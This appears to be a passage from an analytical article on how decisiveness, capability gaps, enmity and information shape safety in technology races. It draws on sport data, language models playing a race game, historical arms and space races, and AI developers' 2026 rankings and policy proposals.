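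Evidence from professional sport suggests that competitors may gamble at one distance from the leader and give up at another. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied weightlifters, who announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those at the top and those far behind took less. This fits a simple account in which a gamble is worthwhile only if success would be enough to win. But a failed lift mainly harms the lifter, so this is weak evidence of how people behave when a disaster would harm everyone.

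### How language models play

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same game. They compared seven models with the people in the original experiment over the first five rounds, using 60 records of play for each model. People chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

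Players with similar averages can still play differently. Pham and colleagues measured which facts about the race best predicted each player's next move. For people, the best predictor was the rival's last move, which accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight. For GPT-5-nano, that move accounted for only 4 percent, while the gap in progress accounted for 44 percent. Human play was also more varied. The human games covered all eleven patterns the analysis found, while almost all of GPT-5-nano's games followed a few cautious ones.

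In larger races, with three to five players, falling behind did not consistently lead to more risk-taking. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, which is consistent with falling behind encouraging risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model chose the unsafe move 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that frequent unsafe moves put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe move about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position.

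The description of the executive affected the rate of unsafe moves far more than the state of the race did. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised that rate by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing one sentence in the prompt can therefore produce almost any level of recklessness in a simulated race.

A language model may also fail to track whether it is ahead or behind in the race. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The test didn't include any of the seven models that Pham and colleagues compared with people, so those models' responses to being ahead or behind could reflect either strategy or similar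 mistakes.

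## Setting the numbers for a real race

Applying the model to a real race requires choosing values for decisiveness, the capability spread and enmity, and deciding what the racers know about each other. Decisiveness is the hardest to choose because nobody can observe luck directly.

### Estimating decisiveness from past contests

When the same competitors meet many times, a statistician can estimate m from how often a lead of a given size turned into a win. Jia and colleagues review attempts to do this with data from sport, war and laboratory experiments, and note that there are few such attempts compared with the amount of theory.

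The data must meet the Ford condition, which requires that however the competitors are divided into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. If one group wins every contest against the other, raising its members' ratings always improves the fit, so there is no best estimate.

A race that two states run only once can't meet this condition. Suppose one state led by 0.2 in performance and won. A higher m makes that result more likely, so the best-fitting m is infinite. If the trailing state won, the best-fitting m is zero.

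Prior beliefs help only a little. Someone who thought m was equally likely to be 2 or 10 would give 10 a probability of 60 percent after seeing the leader win, or 23 percent after seeing the laggard win. Even a hundred races with the same lead would give only a rough estimate of m. If the true m were 5, the 95 percent confidence interval would typically run from about 2.8 to 7.2.

These calculations assume that the statistician knows each racer's performance, but researchers usually have to rely on substitutes. Studies of war, for example, have used casualties or troop numbers, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Random errors in measuring a lead look much like luck in the data, so they tend to make a contest seem less decisive than it was.

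Effort also depends on how the contest is going. When Jia estimated contest success functions from professional basketball, he removed games in which a team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, because coaches then often rest their best players. He also removed games after March 31, when some teams already know their final standing. Technology races are too rare for researchers to drop cases this way. In the race model, the leader also always responds to its position, by turning part of its advantage into safety.

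The shape of the luck distribution is also hard to determine from data. In 1965, Burke and Zinnes found that the probit function predicted three sets of data considerably better than the logistic function. A year later, Hohle found the logistic function more accurate on all six sets he examined. In a 1983 survey, Batchelder concluded that telling the two apart would take an unrealistic amount of data. The choice matters for safety because, as the comparison of luck distributions showed, the functions differ most for racers who are far behind.

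### Measuring the capability spread

The average gap between two racers is a third of µ, so a modeller could estimate µ by measuring the average gap and multiplying by three. The gap must be in the model's unit, which is the performance a racer gives up by taking complete precautions. If rivals are three months apart on average and complete precautions would delay a racer by a year, the average gap is 0.25 and µ is 0.75.

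However, outsiders can observe only performance, not capability. In the earlier race with an enmity of 1 and m = 5, a capability gap of 0.67 produced a performance gap of only 0.2, because the leader was more careful than the laggard. A modeller who mistook the performance gap for the capability gap would set µ at 0.6 instead of 2. With public information, this error would raise the predicted average risk from 37 to 57 percent.

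Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest thinking of capability as the product of existing attributes such as GDP and military spending. This avoids the problem of using performance, but it requires a way to convert money into performance. It is also little help in judging a state that is rich but has few experts in the technology.

### Five historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate the effects of information and a fifth to illustrate decisiveness.

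| Case | What it should illustrate | Predicted risk | What the evidence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile race | Private information, large gap | High | Numbers of missiles |
| Space race | Public information, small gap | High | Priorities and launch dates |
| South Africa's bomb | Private information, small gap | Low | Little reaction abroad |
| Non-proliferation treaty | Public information, large gap | Low | States staying out |
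| Manhattan Project | Rising decisiveness | Rising | Secrecy, spending and the first test |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took a risky path in the missile race because it believed it was behind. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with 40 of its own.

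But the United States then went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead, so its earlier mistake can't be the main explanation. The number of missiles also doesn't measure how carefully either side developed them. Private information in the model is also different from a false belief. A racer with private information knows the range of its rival's possible capabilities and makes no systematic mistake about it, whereas the Air Force badly overestimated one particular rival.

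The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority before the launch, but he did afterwards. An American satellite launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. This response supports the claim that a public demonstration can make a close rival hurry. The failed launch is the only sign of extra risk in this period, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less dangerous overall than other technology races. Sputnik also made winning seem more important, so it may have raised enmity as well as revealing capability.

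South Africa began developing nuclear weapons in secret in 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. All six were fission bombs, although Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the first as thermonuclear, which is a more complex design. They credit secrecy with preventing a race. But the case doesn't fit a scenario in which a capable leader is slightly ahead, since both superpowers were far ahead of South Africa. Its other rivals may have stayed out because they couldn't have built a bomb anyway. South Africa's caution about being discovered also isn't evidence that it was cautious about accidents.

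Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states such as Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, stayed out because everybody could see how far behind they were. But these states weren't competing to be first with a new technology. They also faced retaliation if they tried to build a bomb and gained technology if they didn't, and the model includes neither incentive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest adding the cost of competing to the model, so that a state can choose to stay out.

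In the model as it stands, a laggard can't leave the race, and seeing a large gap can make it less careful. With public information, an enmity of 0.9 and m = 5, two evenly matched racers each choose a safety level of 0.44, while a racer one unit behind chooses 0.34. The unequal race is still much safer, with a risk of 10 percent instead of 56 percent, but only because the leader takes complete precautions and usually wins. The article's table of cases shows the opposite effect on the risks that laggards take.

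Emery-Xu and colleagues can't measure m for the Manhattan Project, so they infer what states believed about it from how confident scientists sounded. Early estimates of the critical mass (the amount of uranium-235 a bomb would need) ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, which they read as a sign of low m. They read the accurate forecasts of 1942 as a sign that m had risen.

However, the critical mass was the same for every country. If a bomb had needed 44 tons, both the American and German projects would have been in trouble. In the logistic function, only the difference between the racers' luck matters, so anything that helps or harms both equally cancels out. The estimates therefore show great uncertainty about whether anyone could build a bomb soon, but not necessarily about who would be first. A wide range of estimates would suggest a low m if each country had relied on a different figure.

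Expecting rapid progress is also a poor guide to m. A field can advance quickly while first place keeps changing, or slowly with one competitor always ahead. If a modeller infers m from how much risk a state took, they can't then use that state's behaviour as evidence that high m leads to risk-taking.

The project provides better evidence about information. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. This fits the model's prediction that a leader can slow down when it sees that its rival is far behind, although it is one man's view in hindsight.

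### AI development at the end of 2026

Armstrong and colleagues built their model for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list AI as a possible application of theirs. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a race needs a clear goal, which for the states they discuss is AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. They doubt that the first state to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task) would gain that much power, and they don't think such a race is under way. If losers could catch up later, enmity would be lower than talk of a race suggests.

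**Gaps between developers.** The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an index. In January 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 50, 49 and 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Google later took a four-point lead, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By mid-July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 60, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50, up from two in early June. Only three of the six had a model above 55.

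These figures suggest that the leading developers are close, but the race model does not measure performance in index points, and nobody knows how many points a lab would lose by taking complete precautions. The gaps also depend on the tests. In July, Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis gave them 50 and 47 on a revised set of tests. Raschka warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

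On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five days later, after another change of tests, it ranked the two level (*GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Astra did better at complex command-line work, and Fable 5.1 did better at long office projects and scientific programming. Which model is ahead therefore depends on which skills would win the race.

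**Decisiveness.** Google's year seems to suggest that m is low. In early September its best model ranked tenth, and the flagship it had promised for June had still not appeared, as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* put Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again at zero. On October 28 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Its successor, Gemini 4 Neon, scored a point higher on a Google slide that the software developer Willison reproduced, but by November 18 it ranked only third, behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

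But a high m would produce the same pattern if the labs were nearly level. A leader that wins 62 percent of the time could have a lead of 0.1 with m = 5 or 0.01 with m = 50. First place also tends to go to whichever lab has released a model most recently. Above all, the index measures performance, while m describes how performance affects the chance of winning the final prize, which no lab has won yet.

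Other clues about m also conflict. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a high m when a technology is a new version of an existing one, which describes most AI releases. A small lead could also grow quickly if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. But nobody has built the kind of AI that would end the race, and developers may still need new ideas to build it.

Gan tries to estimate how much a lead improves a lab's odds from how racing labs divide their computing power. The figure given earlier, that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5, fits labs that put half of their computing power into capability research, but only if the prize for leading is half of what the labs together stand to gain. The same split would imply a multiplier of 6 if the prize were a quarter of the total, and 1.8 if it were three quarters.

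Turning these multipliers into m also requires guessing how many months complete precautions would delay a racer. Gan's common rule, which removes most of the risk, delays the most powerful AI by 51 months. The next table gives the disaster risk in the two-racer model for level racers with an enmity of 1 who know each other's capabilities.

| Cost of complete precautions | One-year lead multiplies odds by 1.8 | By 2.5 | By 6 |
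|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 24 months | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| 51 months | 22% | 48% | 74% |

The results in the table range from complete safety to probable disaster, and most of them are consistent with the public record. For example, the middle column corresponds to an m of 0.9 in the first row and 3.8 in the last.

The model also assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions. If disaster followed only 75 percent of the time, the 48 percent risk in the table would rise to 61 percent, because each precaution would prevent less harm but take just as much time, so the racers would take fewer. If disaster followed only 25 percent of the time, they would take no precautions at all, and the risk would be 25 percent.

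**Information.** Fudenberg and Koh note that AI labs often keep their internal capabilities private until deployment, and public rankings cover only released models. Google's best released model ranked tenth in early September and first eight weeks later, a change outsiders could not see coming from the rankings. The best description is probably private information with delayed and unreliable news about rivals, which falls between the published cases. The length of the delay isn't public and may differ from lab to lab.

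Safety levels are even harder to observe. In the model, s is the probability that a lab's most powerful system will work without disaster. In December Artificial Analysis introduced a safety index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is useful to customers, but it doesn't measure s.

### What the models advise

Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend disclosing capabilities while a technology is new and decisiveness is low. This advice requires that secrecy be more dangerous than disclosure at low m, and that rivals believe what they are told. In their main example, the first result came from the faulty formula. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly sharing its capabilities, but it was far behind and hoped to win concessions by bluffing, a motive the model leaves out.

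Fudenberg and Koh make a different case for disclosure. They suggest that AI firms commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the firm. If one firm then starts to race, the others find out before it has built a large lead. As before, this helps only when the danger is in the middle range, where restraint depends on a quick response to cheating.

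Audits don't necessarily provide this kind of information. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks them to set up internal controls and external audits but doesn't require them to publish the results or limit their speed. Gan finds that raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs would offset part of the gain by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Both reductions depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works.

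Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend secrecy for the final stage of a race, when decisiveness is high. In their main example, though, secrecy makes almost no difference when luck plays no part. It helps in such races only if the capability spread is large enough for the level of enmity and the secret holds. Soviet spies probably saved their country's atomic bomb programme a year or two, so failed secrecy can strengthen a rival as well as inform it.

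Another suggestion is to give laggards technology or money to stay out of the race. This works only if they do stay out, as states promise to do under the non-proliferation treaty. If they take the technology and keep racing, the gap narrows. In the public-information race with an enmity of 1 and m = 5, reducing the gap from 0.67 to 0.3 raises the risk from 38 to 55 percent. Sharing everything at once lowers the risk in Gan's model, because no lab can then get ahead. Sharing only some findings, or sharing them late, could narrow the gap without ending the contest.

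Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn governments against believing hype about rapid, certain progress, because a state that thinks a race is decisive will cut safety even if it isn't. They suggest that a state might also cut safety merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. Their 2023 example of possible hype was the excitement about large language models, which they contrasted with experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made that a poor example, but the warning still applies to claims that a small lead will settle the race, which could be wrong even if AI keeps improving quickly.
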